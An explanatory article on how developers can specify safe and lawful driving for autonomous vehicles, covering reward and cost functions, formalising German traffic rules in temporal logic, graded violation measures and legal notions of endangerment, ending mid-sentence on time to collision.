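# How to specify the rules of safe and lawful driving for autonomous vehicles without reducing them to one reward

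## How a self-driving car is told what counts as bad driving

An autonomous vehicle drives itself, with no person watching the road and ready to take over. In an ordinary car, the driver decides what to do as situations arise, but the developers of an autonomous vehicle have to state in advance what the system must do, may do and must not do. Such a statement is called a specification if it is precise enough to test a system against. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte et al., 2024) assigns responsibility for how the car moves through traffic to the human driver up to Level 2 of the automation scale set by the engineering body SAE International, and to the system from Level 3 on.

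Even a simple rule, such as stopping when someone wants to use a pedestrian crossing, leaves open what the car should do if a person steps into the road a few metres beside the markings. A developer might assume that an adult there would let the car go first, but that a child might think they had right of way. Passengers may expect the car to stop only when a collision is imminent, while pedestrians may expect it to slow down early. Salem and colleagues use this example to argue that developers cannot avoid such assumptions and should write them down. They define a behaviour specification as a consistent set of requirements on the manoeuvres that a vehicle may perform under specified conditions.

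For written requirements to affect how a car drives, they have to be built into its software. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) divides driving software into two families. Modular systems split the task into perception, localisation, planning and control. End-to-end systems learn to go directly from sensor data to driving decisions.

### Planners and their costs

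In a modular system, the planner decides where the car goes next. It uses the map, the car's position and speed, and the positions and predicted movements of other road users to generate a set of candidate trajectories, usually a few seconds long. A trajectory is the car's path and speed over time, together with what the other road users do. The planner controls only the car's part and relies on predictions for the rest. In one candidate the car might brake to a stop, in another it might hold its speed, and in a third it might swing out to the left.

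The planner discards the candidate trajectories that the car could not physically follow and computes a cost for each of the others. Undesirable features, such as a second of delay, a sharp turn of the wheel or a small gap to a cyclist, each add to the cost. The lowest-cost trajectory goes to the controller, which turns it into steering, acceleration and braking. The planner repeats the process a fraction of a second later with new sensor data. Developers express what they consider bad driving through the cost, and the planner compares trajectories only by their total costs, even when they differ in many ways.

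### Policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The system, usually in a simulator, acts in a given situation, observes what follows and receives a number that rates the step. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards behaviour that results in higher numbers.

In reinforcement learning, a state describes the situation at one moment, including the car's speed, the lane markings and the positions of everyone nearby. An action is what the system does in that state. It can be as coarse as "change lanes" or as fine as a steering angle, and Abouelazm and colleagues report uses of reinforcement learning at both levels and at the level of trajectories in between. The policy is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each state. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) formally defines it as a function that assigns a probability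 to every possible action in each state.

The reward is the number that the system receives at each step. It depends on the state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the state that comes next, $s_{t+1}$. Adding up the rewards over a whole trajectory $\tau$, from the first state to the last state $s_T$, gives the return:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

As an invented example, suppose a designer sets a reward of −1 for every second a car spends behind an obstacle and +50 for getting past it. A car that waits thirty seconds and then drives on has a return, or total reward, of 20. Many systems also add up rewards but count later ones somewhat less, which is called discounting.

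One trajectory is not enough to judge a policy, because traffic involves chance. A car following the same policy may meet an empty road on one run and a truck on the next. The score of a policy $\pi$ is therefore its expected return, $J(\pi) = E[G(\tau)]$, which developers can estimate by averaging the return over many runs. Knox and colleagues describe many learning algorithms as alternating between estimating the current policy's score from experience and using that estimate to choose a better policy.

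A planner's cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so searching for the lowest-cost trajectory is the same as searching for the one with the highest return. A planner compares trajectories while the car is driving, whereas a learning system compares policies during training, and the trained policy then produces actions without computing the reward. This difference hardly affects what the cost or reward should include, and Abouelazm and colleagues say that the shortcomings they find in reward functions extend to the objective functions of modular systems.

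According to Knox and colleagues, the number ought to account for progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the vehicle, such as pollution. The designer has to express each of these as a quantity and then combine the quantities into a single real number. Published reward functions differ a good deal in what they include, but with all of them an optimiser can only maximise the number its designers chose. If that number ranks two kinds of driving in the wrong order, better optimisation will not correct the ranking.

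### Three kinds of wrong

Besides collisions and obedience to the law, that list includes endangerment, which falls between them and is easy to overlook. A traffic violation breaks a specific road rule, whether or not it puts anyone at risk. Endangerment means putting someone in danger, whether or not harm follows. Serious harm means a person's death or serious injury.

Lawmakers drew distinctions like these long before self-driving cars existed. Germany's road traffic regulations, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2013), open with a general duty. Section 1(2) requires road users not to harm or endanger anyone else, and not to obstruct or inconvenience anyone more than the circumstances make unavoidable.

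The sentence places an unqualified ban on harming or endangering others. It bans obstructing them, for instance by holding up the cars behind, or inconveniencing them, for instance with noise or exhaust fumes, only beyond what the situation makes unavoidable. The specific rules use the same terms as conditions. Drivers may change lanes only if they can rule out endangering others, and drivers who have to give way may go on only if they will neither endanger nor substantially obstruct whoever has priority. A court or an engineer applying these rules must therefore distinguish obstruction from danger.

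Harm, the first item on the list in section 1(2), includes a scratched door as well as a broken leg, so serious harm is a narrower category. This narrower category also has official backing in the administrative instructions on section 1. Since November 2021, they have made traffic safety the highest aim and "Vision Zero", meaning no accidents with deaths or serious injuries, the basis of all traffic measures. *VwV-StVO 2021 alt*, from the cyclists' federation ADFC, sets the old and new texts side by side. The instructions bind the authorities but not the courts, according to *Einzelfragen zur Straßenverkehrsordnung* (2021), a briefing from the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

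Under section 49 of the regulations, a negligent or intentional breach of the general duty in section 1(2) is an administrative offence, listed alongside breaches of the rules on speed, distance and overtaking. In that sense, anyone who endangers another road user in Germany also breaks a traffic rule. If every breach of the general duty counted as a traffic violation, endangerment would no longer be a separate category. The definition of a traffic violation above therefore requires the breach of a specific rule, one that sets out what drivers must do at a line, a sign or a junction. The general duty requires drivers to avoid a result but lets them decide how.

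### A van in the lane

Suppose an autonomous vehicle is driving through a German town on a road with one lane in each direction and a solid line between them. A van is standing at the right-hand kerb ahead, leaving just enough room for the car's body to fit between it and the line, but no safe margin. If the van is parked, its driver has broken the rule against parking where less than three metres of lane remain beside a solid line. The car's options and their possible consequences depend on who else is on the road.

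| Case | What happens | Specific rule broken? | Someone endangered? | Serious harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | The car waits behind the van | No | No | No |
| L | The car crosses the solid line on an empty road | Yes | No | No |
| E | The car crosses the line and forces an oncoming car to brake hard | Yes | Yes | No |
| P | The car stays in its lane and squeezes past a pedestrian with centimetres to spare | No | Yes | No |
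| H | The car drives as in P, but strikes and seriously injures the pedestrian | No | Yes | Yes |

Waiting is the cautious choice, but it delays the passengers and everybody behind them. The car may be obstructing others, which section 1(2) permits as far as the circumstances make it unavoidable.

Crossing a solid line can be illegal even when it endangers no one. The German rule, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, forbids drivers to cross the line even partly, and requires them to stay to the right of it where it separates off the oncoming lane. Where a broken line runs beside the solid one, drivers on the broken side may cross if they do not endanger traffic. A solid line on its own has no such exception, so a car that crosses it on an empty road, with a clear view in both directions, still breaks the rule.

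In E the car breaks the same rule and a second one, which requires a driver who wants to pass a stationary vehicle on the left to let oncoming traffic through first. It also puts the people in the oncoming car at risk. The difference between L and E is the oncoming traffic, so the two can look identical on a map of the car's path.

Whether P breaks a specific rule depends on which way the pedestrian is walking. A motorist who overtakes a pedestrian must leave at least 1.5 metres in town and 2 metres outside it, so squeezing past a pedestrian walking in the same direction as the car would break this rule. P therefore assumes that the pedestrian is walking along the side of the van towards the car. The Petitionsausschuss des Deutschen Bundestages (2024), the petitions committee of the German parliament, considered a citizen's request to apply the fixed distances to oncoming pedestrians too.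 It confirmed that they apply only to overtaking, which means passing someone who is moving in the same direction or waiting because of traffic. It declined to recommend a change because people being overtaken cannot see the car approaching and may be startled, whereas people facing the car usually notice it early.

The law still protects the pedestrian in P. According to the committee, the courts expect drivers to keep at least one metre from oncoming pedestrians, and probably more at higher speeds, but no specific rule sets that distance. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages trace the duty to keep enough distance when not overtaking to section 1(2) and the rule on keeping right, and they note that a court's reading of the law in one case does not formally bind later courts. The pedestrian in the example must also be a healthy adult, because a separate provision requires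 drivers to rule out any danger to children, elderly people and people in need of help. Under these conditions, P is dangerous but breaks no specific rule, so a program that checked the car's path against the solid line, the speed limit and the overtaking distances would find nothing wrong.

The car drives the same way in P and H, but in H the pedestrian is injured. In the notation of reinforcement learning, the states and actions are the same until the last moment, when the pedestrian either sways a little towards the car or does not, so only the next state differs. A reward function takes the next state as an input, so it can give H a far worse number than P. But a policy chooses actions, and no action can guarantee P rather than H. If the pedestrian sways on one pass in a hundred, a policy of squeezing past will produce P ninety-nine times and H once, and the system is no more careful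 when it produces P, because only luck separates the two outcomes.

Each of the three categories, used alone, misses or confuses some of these cases. An inspector who looked only for breaches of specific rules would fault L and pass H. One who looked only for injuries would fault H but could not tell E from W. One who looked only for danger would miss L and rate P and H the same, which may be right as a judgement of the driving but is hard to accept as an account of what happened to the pedestrian. A developer therefore needs all three categories and must decide how to combine them. The usual method is to add them up as penalties. Other methods set hard limits that no gain elsewhere can override, rank measures of violation by priority in a rulebook, or attach exceptions to the rules. A developer choosing among these methods needs to know which can distinguish all five cases.

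## Traffic violations: turning a road rule into something a computer can check

In case L, the car crosses a solid line on an empty road and puts nobody in danger. Neither danger nor motive appears in the wording of the German rule. A driver who drifts over the line through inattention also commits an offence. A court may consider how attentive the driver was before it imposes a fine. But whether the car broke the rule depends on outward conduct: where the car was, how fast it was going and which signs and markings applied there. An autonomous vehicle can record all of this while driving, so a program can in principle check it.

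Other rules, such as the one on changing lanes, do make danger a condition, so a program can check them only after its developers decide how to measure danger.

### The legal duty to obey traffic rules

Section 1e(2) of Germany's road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, requires autonomous vehicles to be able to follow the traffic rules by themselves (Sasdelli, Steffes and colleagues, *A Normal Form for Representing Legal Norms*, 2025).

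On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Manufacturers will have to demonstrate "compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track testing, and real‑world trials", according to a UN statement in WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Their systems must also drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

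The forum voted on the same text twice, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. One vote placed it under a 1958 agreement, whose members accept each other's vehicles without further checks. The other placed it under a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China but does not require members to accept each other's vehicles.

The regulation under the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. The United Nations received the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 28 July 2026, according to its treaty notice (United Nations, 2026). The draft counts as adopted unless the member countries block it within six months, which fits the January 2027 start that a UN official predicted to the news agency AFP. Guidance on what evidence manufacturers should provide was still a draft, which a working party was due to discuss in September 2026, according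 to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

A manufacturer that has to prove compliance needs a way to check whether a given trajectory obeys the traffic code, and the text of the code rarely provides one.

### From legal text to formula

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues set out a four-step procedure in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), using German motorways as their example. They first collect the law that bears on a rule, including court decisions and legal commentary. They then restate the rule in exact everyday language, so that lawyers can check it before anyone writes a formula. Next, they define its terms as predicates, which are conditions that are either true or false at any given moment, such as "the car is at a standstill". Finally, they combine the predicates into a formula.

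Most traffic rules involve a sequence of events, so the formula needs a way to refer to time. Temporal logic adds time operators to "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$), "not" ($\lnot$) and "if … then" ($\Rightarrow$).

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $G\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds now and at every later moment |
| $F\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds now or at some later moment |
| $X\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at the next moment |
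| $O\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds now or held at some earlier moment |
| $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ | $\varphi$ holds until $\psi$ does |

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) used basic linear temporal logic, which can express that one event comes before another but not how long something lasts. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) therefore used metric temporal logic, which attaches a time interval to an operator. For example, $G_{[0,3]}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds throughout the next three seconds.

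### A stop sign, step by step

The German stop sign requires drivers to stop and give way. Salem and colleagues note that ISO/TR 4804, an industry report on automated driving, uses the stop sign as its example of a rule that developers may be able to apply directly. But for a program to check even the requirement to stop, developers have to specify where the car must stop, what counts as stopping and how long the stop must last.

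Maierhofer and colleagues restate the rule to require that, before entering the intersection, the car stand still in front of the stop line for a minimum time, which they set at 3.0 seconds. The line counts as "close ahead" when it is in front of the car and less than 1.0 metre away. The car counts as standing still when its speed is within 0.1 metres per second of zero, which allows for measurement error. They list all three values as parameters that the user can set.

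The car "passes the line" at the moment when the line is close ahead and, one time step later, no longer is. With these terms, the rule becomes:

$$G\big((\text{passes line} \land \text{stop sign} \land \lnot\,\text{traffic light}) \Rightarrow O\,(G_{[0,3]}(\text{line close ahead} \land \text{standstill}))\big)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The innermost part is true at a given moment if the car stands still close to the line for three seconds starting then. The $O$ before it requires such a moment to have occurred already. The "if" part limits this requirement to cars passing the line at a stop sign where no working traffic light controls the junction. The outer $G$ applies the whole condition at every moment of the drive.

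The following invented recording has one measurement per second. The distance is from the front bumper to the stop line, and it is negative when the bumper is past the line.

| Time (s) | Distance to line (m) | Speed (m/s) | Line close ahead? | Standstill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.60 | 5.0 | No | No |
| 1 | 1.85 | 2.5 | No | No |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.0 | Yes | Yes |
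| 4 | 0.60 | 0.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.10 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| 7 | −1.40 | 2.0 | No | No |

The car passes the line at second 6, so the program checks whether the car stood still for three seconds at some point before then. It did, starting at second 2, so it obeyed the rule. The program would report a violation if the car had set off a second earlier, after a complete stop of two seconds, or if it had stood for ten seconds 1.4 metres short of the line and then driven on, although a police officer might well let the driver go in either case.

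The formula can also miss a real violation. Suppose a car drives straight through at 5 metres per second and is recorded 3 metres before the line at one measurement and 2 metres past it at the next. The line is not close ahead at either moment, so the car never "passes the line" in the defined sense, and the program reports no violation. More frequent measurements solve this problem. At 25 per second, a car would have to exceed 90 km/h to cross the one-metre zone between measurements.

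Another gap comes from the operator $O$, which covers everything since the start of the recording. On a drive past several stop signs, a proper stop at the first would satisfy the formula at all the others. The formula therefore depends on Maierhofer and colleagues' assumption that each recording contains only one intersection. For a real vehicle, they propose updating the scene frequently.

### What the formulas find in real traffic

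Maierhofer and colleagues tested their intersection rules on drone recordings of two German intersections. About 90% of the vehicles satisfied the stop-sign rule. Most of the rest rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just after it.

The 90% figure overstates how often drivers obeyed the stop sign, because an "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false. A vehicle that never passes the sign satisfies the rule automatically, and most vehicles in the recordings never passed it. About a tenth of all vehicles broke the rule, so more than one in five of those that passed the sign must have broken it.

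The same effect appeared with the motorway rules. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 recorded vehicles and found that all of them complied with the bans on stopping, turning round and reversing, and with the duty to leave an emergency lane in congestion. They note that none of these situations came up in the recordings. The results show that the formulas raise no false alarms in ordinary traffic, but not whether they would detect a real offence. The Munich group therefore also tested its intersection rules on hand-built scenes in which a vehicle breaks a particular rule.

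Many vehicles broke other motorway rules. About 63% kept a safe distance and 78% kept to the speed limit, but only 37% obeyed all the rules tested. The violation rates for the individual rules add up to about 65%, and about 63% of vehicles broke at least one rule, so fewer than 2% can have broken more than one. The drivers who followed too closely and those who drove too fast were therefore mostly different people.

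These results pose a problem for a developer whose system must both obey the traffic rules and match a competent human driver. If competent driving means what most drivers do, the two requirements conflict on the motorway, at least when compliance is measured with these formulas. The violation rates do not show whether the drivers or the thresholds are at fault.

### When the text is not the law

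The solid line in case L seems simpler than the stop sign, since the rule contains no duration or distance. A direct translation would be:

$$G(\text{solid line} \Rightarrow \lnot\,\text{on or over the line})$$

Sasdelli and colleagues discuss almost the same scene, an autonomous vehicle on a road with a solid line and an object blocking its lane. They write the rule in first-order logic, which has predicates but no operators for time, and conclude that the vehicle must wait. They then explain that this is wrong because German courts allow a driver to cross the solid line to pass an obstacle, although the text of the regulations contains no such exception. They attribute the error to translating the wording of the regulations instead of the law as courts apply it.

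The exception covers passing a stationary obstacle but not overtaking, which in German law includes going past a vehicle waiting in traffic. If the van in the street scene is parked, case L breaks the written rule but the courts excuse it. If the van is waiting in a queue, the same trajectory is an unexcused violation. A program therefore has to determine why the van is stationary, which may not be possible from the car's sensor data.

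Adding such details makes the formula more faithful to the law but harder to use. For example, the distance a driver must keep from a stationary vehicle depends on the width of the road, the type of vehicle and whether people are visible inside it, all of which the car would have to recognise. Sasdelli and colleagues also warn that the time needed to compute whether a manoeuvre is legal can grow exponentially as a formalisation becomes more detailed. This mainly affects planners, which have to search through many possible manoeuvres in a fraction of a second. Checking one finished recording against a fixed formula takes far less computation.

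### Putting numbers on open terms

Legislators often use terms whose precise meaning they leave to the courts. Traffic codes in the United States commonly forbid drivers to follow another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent". The German rule is somewhat more definite. It requires drivers to leave enough room to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, but it doesn't specify a distance in metres either.

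Maierhofer and colleagues calculate the distance from the physics of braking. For a car $k$ behind a car $p$, they require a gap larger than:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_k^2}{2|a_k|} - \frac{v_p^2}{2|a_p|} + v_k t_d$$

The first term is the distance the car behind needs to stop from speed $v_k$ when it brakes at $a_k$. The second is the stopping distance of the car ahead, which gives the car behind extra room because the car ahead keeps moving while it brakes. The third is how far the car behind travels during its reaction time $t_d$. If a third vehicle cuts in and uses up the gap, the car behind has three seconds to restore it.

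In their test on recorded traffic, Maierhofer and colleagues assumed that the car behind can brake at 10 metres per second squared and the one ahead at 10.5, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. If both cars are travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres per second), the required gap is 45.0 − 42.9 + 9.0, or about 11 metres. With a reaction time of one second, it would be about 32 metres. A car following at 20 metres would therefore be legal if the assumed reaction time were 0.3 seconds but illegal if it were one second.

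Chinese motorway rules avoid the problem by stating distances. *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) formalises them as a minimum of 100 metres above 100 km/h and 50 metres at lower speeds. At 108 km/h, this minimum is about nine times the 11 metres that the German formula gives with its original settings. Fixed distances are easy to check but can produce absurd results. Because the paper monitors the distance at all times, a car in a traffic jam violates the condition as written whenever it is less than 50 metres behind the car ahead.

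The law states some distances, but Ma and colleagues had to choose other thresholds themselves. They allow a car to straddle a lane marking for up to six seconds and require it to pass a slower vehicle with a speed difference of at least 15 metres per second. They base these values on an earlier statistical analysis. Their system checks planned trajectories against the rules and replaces any that break one. In tests based on recorded Chinese traffic, it raised the compliance rate from 13.85% to 84.46%. Both figures measure compliance with the chosen thresholds, and a court might choose different ones.

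Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether open terms should have numbers. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic laws are imprecise because courts must decide cases with little evidence, whereas autonomous vehicles record what happens around them and can support precise rules. But another reason for open terms is that they let a court take account of fog, a swaying trailer or a situation nobody foresaw. The formula can account for some of these circumstances through its braking and reaction values, but only those its developers have thought of.

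A developer can avoid part of the difficulty by having the car always keep a gap large enough to satisfy any court. The car then complies with the rule, wherever the exact legal boundary lies. Because a smaller gap may still be legal, this margin works well as an instruction to a planner but badly as a test for judging other drivers. Very large gaps also slow down the traffic behind the car and encourage other drivers to cut in.

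### How badly did the car break the rule?

All the formulas so far give only a yes-or-no answer. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, object that this leaves no room for reasonable deviations, such as briefly exceeding the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. A planner or learning system also needs a way to determine which of two violations is worse.

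Signal temporal logic replaces the true-or-false verdict with a number called robustness. A positive robustness is the margin by which the car satisfies the rule, and a negative one is the margin by which it fails. For a speed limit $v_{\max}$, the robustness at any moment is $v_{\max} - v$. Joining two conditions with "and" takes the smaller of their robustness values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, so the robustness of a whole drive is its robustness at the worst moment.

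Another graded measure multiplies the excess speed by the time for which it lasts, or, if the speed varies, adds up the excess over all moments:

$$M = \int \max(0,\; v(t) - v_{\max})\, dt$$

$M$ is speed multiplied by time, so it is a distance. It measures how much farther the car travels while speeding than it would at the limit in the same time. Three invented drives in a 50 km/h zone show how the measures differ. Apart from the speeding described, each drive stays at or below the limit.

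| Drive | Yes/no | Robustness of "always within the limit" | Excess speed × time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 km/h for ten seconds | Violation | −3 km/h | 8.3 m |
| 70 km/h for one second | Violation | −20 km/h | 5.6 m |
| 70 km/h for ten seconds | Violation | −20 km/h | 55.6 m |

The yes/no check treats all three drives alike. Robustness distinguishes the mild speeder from the other two but scores one second at 70 km/h the same as ten. Excess speed multiplied by time ranks the third drive as by far the worst, but it also rates ten seconds at 53 km/h as worse than one second at 70. Anyone who cares mainly about the force of a possible impact would reverse that order. Choosing a graded measure therefore means deciding what makes one violation worse than another, which the traffic rule itself may not specify.

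The choice matters most when a car is already breaking the rule. Suppose a car enters the 50 km/h zone at 80 km/h, and its planner compares two trajectories over the next two seconds. In one, the car holds its speed. In the other, it brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared and slows to about 66 km/h. With a fixed penalty for every moment above the limit, both trajectories receive the same total penalty, because the car is speeding throughout. Holding its speed takes the car 4 metres further, so any reward for progress gives that trajectory the higher score.

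A planner that looked more than about four seconds ahead would find that braking eventually ends the penalties. Even then, slowing to 60 km/h would not reduce the total penalty unless the car went on to reach 50. A single penalty for the whole trip would be worse, because after the first moment of speeding, further speeding would add no penalty.

Multiplying excess speed by time favours braking at once, since braking lowers the total over the two seconds from 16.7 metres to 12.7. The robustness of "always" does not favour braking, because it depends only on the worst moment. That moment is the start, before braking has any effect, so the value is −30 km/h for both trajectories. Developers can fix this by recalculating the robustness at each step and adding up the results.

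Robustness scores are also hard to compare when a rule combines quantities with different units. Suppose one car rolls towards the stop line at 0.3 metres per second, which exceeds the permitted 0.1 by 0.2. Another stands still for three seconds 1.2 metres before the line, which exceeds the permitted 1.0 metre by 0.2. If a program scores each car by the smaller of its speed and distance margins, both get −0.2, which treats a metre of distance as equal to a metre per second of speed. Developers can rescale the quantities first, but they then have to choose how much distance counts as equal to a given speed.

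### Looking beyond the planning horizon

A well-chosen measure is of little use if the planner detects a violation too late. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car that looks two seconds ahead while overtaking a long truck on a motorway, with a no-overtaking sign further down the road. The planner finds no violation within that horizon, so the car stays in the left lane. When the sign comes within the horizon, the truck is still alongside and the car can no longer move back to the right.

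One approach combines a planner with reinforcement learning. The planner's candidate trajectories last two seconds, and it replans every half second. A neural network estimates how well the car is likely to comply with a rule in the long run from each state it might reach. During training, the network receives the robustness of the rule as a reward, along with a reward for progress towards the destination. The planner subtracts the network's estimate from the cost of a trajectory, so a trajectory that reaches states that tend to lead to violations has a higher cost, even if no violation occurs within its two seconds.

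Huang and colleagues trained the system separately on three German rules: keeping a safe distance, not driving faster than traffic on the left, and staying in the right-hand lane at a no-overtaking sign. They used 100 scenes from drone recordings of German motorways and added no-overtaking signs, since the recordings contained none. They compared the system with a planner that evaluated the robustness of the rules directly, without learning.

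In the no-overtaking scene, the trained network's estimates began to fall about 70 metres before the sign, and fell earlier in the left lane than in the right. The simpler planner's scores did not change until 50 metres before it. The network also did well on the safe-distance rule, but its estimates for the rule about traffic on the left were unstable, probably because that rule depends on the behaviour of many other vehicles.

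Huang and colleagues' claim that their method outperforms the simpler planner is broader than the comparison supports. They present training curves and maps of these scores along the road, but no count of how often either planner broke a rule. The network could also detect the sign from up to 100 metres away, compared with 50 metres for the simpler planner, so part of its head start may come from this longer range. Its training reward added progress to robustness, with weights of 8 and 10, so the system could still learn to accept a violation if the progress was large enough.

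## Endangerment: creating danger without causing a crash

In case P, the car squeezes past a pedestrian without breaking any specific rule. To forbid such driving, developers have to specify what counts as dangerous, but neither lawyers nor engineers have a single definition of danger.

### Abstract and concrete danger

Abstract endangerment is conduct that the law bans because it is typically dangerous, even if nobody was near enough to be hurt. Concrete endangerment requires that a particular person was nearly harmed. Drink-driving in Germany can be either. Section 316 of the criminal code punishes driving while unfit through alcohol or drugs with up to a year in prison, even if the road is empty. Section 315c raises the maximum to five years if the driver "thereby endangers the life or limb of another person" (English translation published by juris).

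Sober drivers can also commit the offence in section 315c, but only if several elements come together. The driver must grossly violate traffic regulations and do so "carelessly", a mild translation of *rücksichtslos*, which means with ruthless disregard for others. The violation must be one of seven listed kinds:

- ignoring the right of way
- overtaking improperly
- driving improperly near a pedestrian crossing
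- driving too fast at junctions, railway crossings or places with poor visibility
- failing to keep right where visibility is poor
- turning, reversing or driving against the traffic on a motorway or main road
- failing to make a stopped vehicle recognisable from far enough away

Finally, the violation must endanger a person's life or limb, or property of significant value. German courts look for a near-accident, in which it was only a matter of luck whether anyone was hurt.

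Case E could meet this description. The oncoming driver had priority, and was in concrete danger if only hard braking at the last moment prevented a crash. The pedestrian in case P was in concrete danger too, but P matches nothing on the list, because the car neither overtook anyone nor drove near a pedestrian crossing. Only the general duty in section 1(2) of the traffic regulations still applies to P, and breaching it is just an administrative offence.

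Section 315d, on illegal street racing, covers both forms of danger and sets a different maximum sentence for each. Taking part in a race carries up to two years in prison, and endangering someone in the process carries up to five. The maximum rises to ten years if the race kills or seriously injures someone.

### Careless, dangerous and reckless driving

British prosecutors can prove dangerous driving without finding a person who was nearly hit, because the law covers danger to anyone. Under section 2A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, people drive dangerously if their driving "falls far below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver" and such a driver would find it obvious that driving in that way was dangerous. An older version of the offence, in the *Road Traffic Act 1972*, required courts to consider the traffic actually on the road and the traffic that "might reasonably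 be expected" there.

Section 3ZA of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* defines careless driving as driving that merely falls below the same standard. The offence does not require danger.

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic – Fatal Offences and Bad Driving* gives examples to help prosecutors choose between dangerous and careless driving offences. Driving much too close to the vehicle in front may be dangerous, or careless if it is momentary or inadvertent. Running a red light may be dangerous if it appears deliberate and careless if inadvertent. Prosecutors should judge a driver's mistake by its nature and circumstances and disregard its consequences. P and H therefore count as equally bad driving, although the injury in H can make other offences apply, which the law defines by death or injury.

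In the United States, whether driving counts as reckless commonly depends on the driver's state of mind. California's vehicle code, for example, requires "willful or wanton disregard for the safety of persons or property". A driver who saw the pedestrian in P and squeezed past anyway might meet that test, while one who never noticed them might not.

| Offence | How bad must the driving be? | Must it create danger? | State of mind |
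|---|---|---|---|
| Careless driving (Britain) | Below the competent and careful driver | No | None required |
| Dangerous driving (Britain) | Far below that driver | Yes, but nobody need have been nearly hit | None required, though what the driver knew counts |
| Endangering road traffic, sober driver (Germany) | Gross violation from a list of seven | Yes, to a particular person or valuable property | Ruthless disregard |
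| Reckless driving (California) | Any driving that shows the disregard | Nobody need have been nearly hit | Wilful or wanton disregard |

An autonomous vehicle has no state of mind, so a court could instead examine that of the people who built it. If engineers knew that their car squeezed past pedestrians and released the software anyway, they showed disregard in the ordinary sense. This approach does not cover behaviour that nobody at the company foresaw.

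The planner's records are another possible substitute. Suppose they show that the planner predicted a 1% chance of hitting the pedestrian and chose the trajectory anyway to save half a minute. That resembles conscious disregard, but a planner may assign a small chance of collision to almost every trajectory, so the court would have to decide what chance is too high. Relying on the records would also favor a planner too crude to predict any danger, because its records would contain no evidence of disregard.

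The British offences largely avoid the problem because they judge the driving against an external standard. They take account of what the driver could be expected to notice and of anything the driver is shown to have known. For a machine, this would cover what its sensors should have detected and what its logs show they did detect. The CPS tells prosecutors to ignore a driver's special skill or lack of it, except for trained police drivers. By analogy, better sensors would not in themselves raise the standard, but everything they detected would count when judging the car's driving.

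### The "careful and competent" standard

Britain has adopted nearly the same phrase for autonomous vehicles. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

The government published a draft on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft standard is that of a careful and competent driver, which the government considers higher than the average driver's because the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. The draft's ten principles describe behaviour, such as responding to hazards early, keeping safe margins in bad weather and interacting safely with the people most at risk.

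The department decided against a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to produce enough data soon, and collision figures would arrive only after the government had authorised a vehicle. Behavioural principles also suit endangerment better, because an assessor can fault P on a test track, while a collision count would include this way of driving only when it ended in a collision, as in H.

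The draft says that developers who compare a vehicle with human drivers should use drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This removes the conflict between obeying the rules and driving like a competent human, but it does so by excluding most drivers, if the German motorway recordings are representative.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The industry association techUK reported in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that by October the department was about to analyse the responses and Parliament still had to approve the final statement. The association supports using behaviours instead of numbers but wants further guidance on how to apply them. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous Vehicles Statement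 Of Safety Principles Consultation*, Clinch and Chamberlayne consider it too weak to require vehicles to "seek to" minimise risk and to be "considerate" around vulnerable people, and their law firm asked for firmer duties.

A specification also needs to set a limit on danger, because no driving is free of risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) found contradictory limits in Germany's implementing regulation for autonomous vehicles. One provision says that their operation must not endanger life and limb, which would ban them altogether if taken literally. Another allows the level of risk typical of local traffic.

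### Time to collision

The simplest measure of danger is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction. When they are heading straight for each other, or one is catching up with the other, it is the gap $d$ divided by the speed at which the gap is closing:

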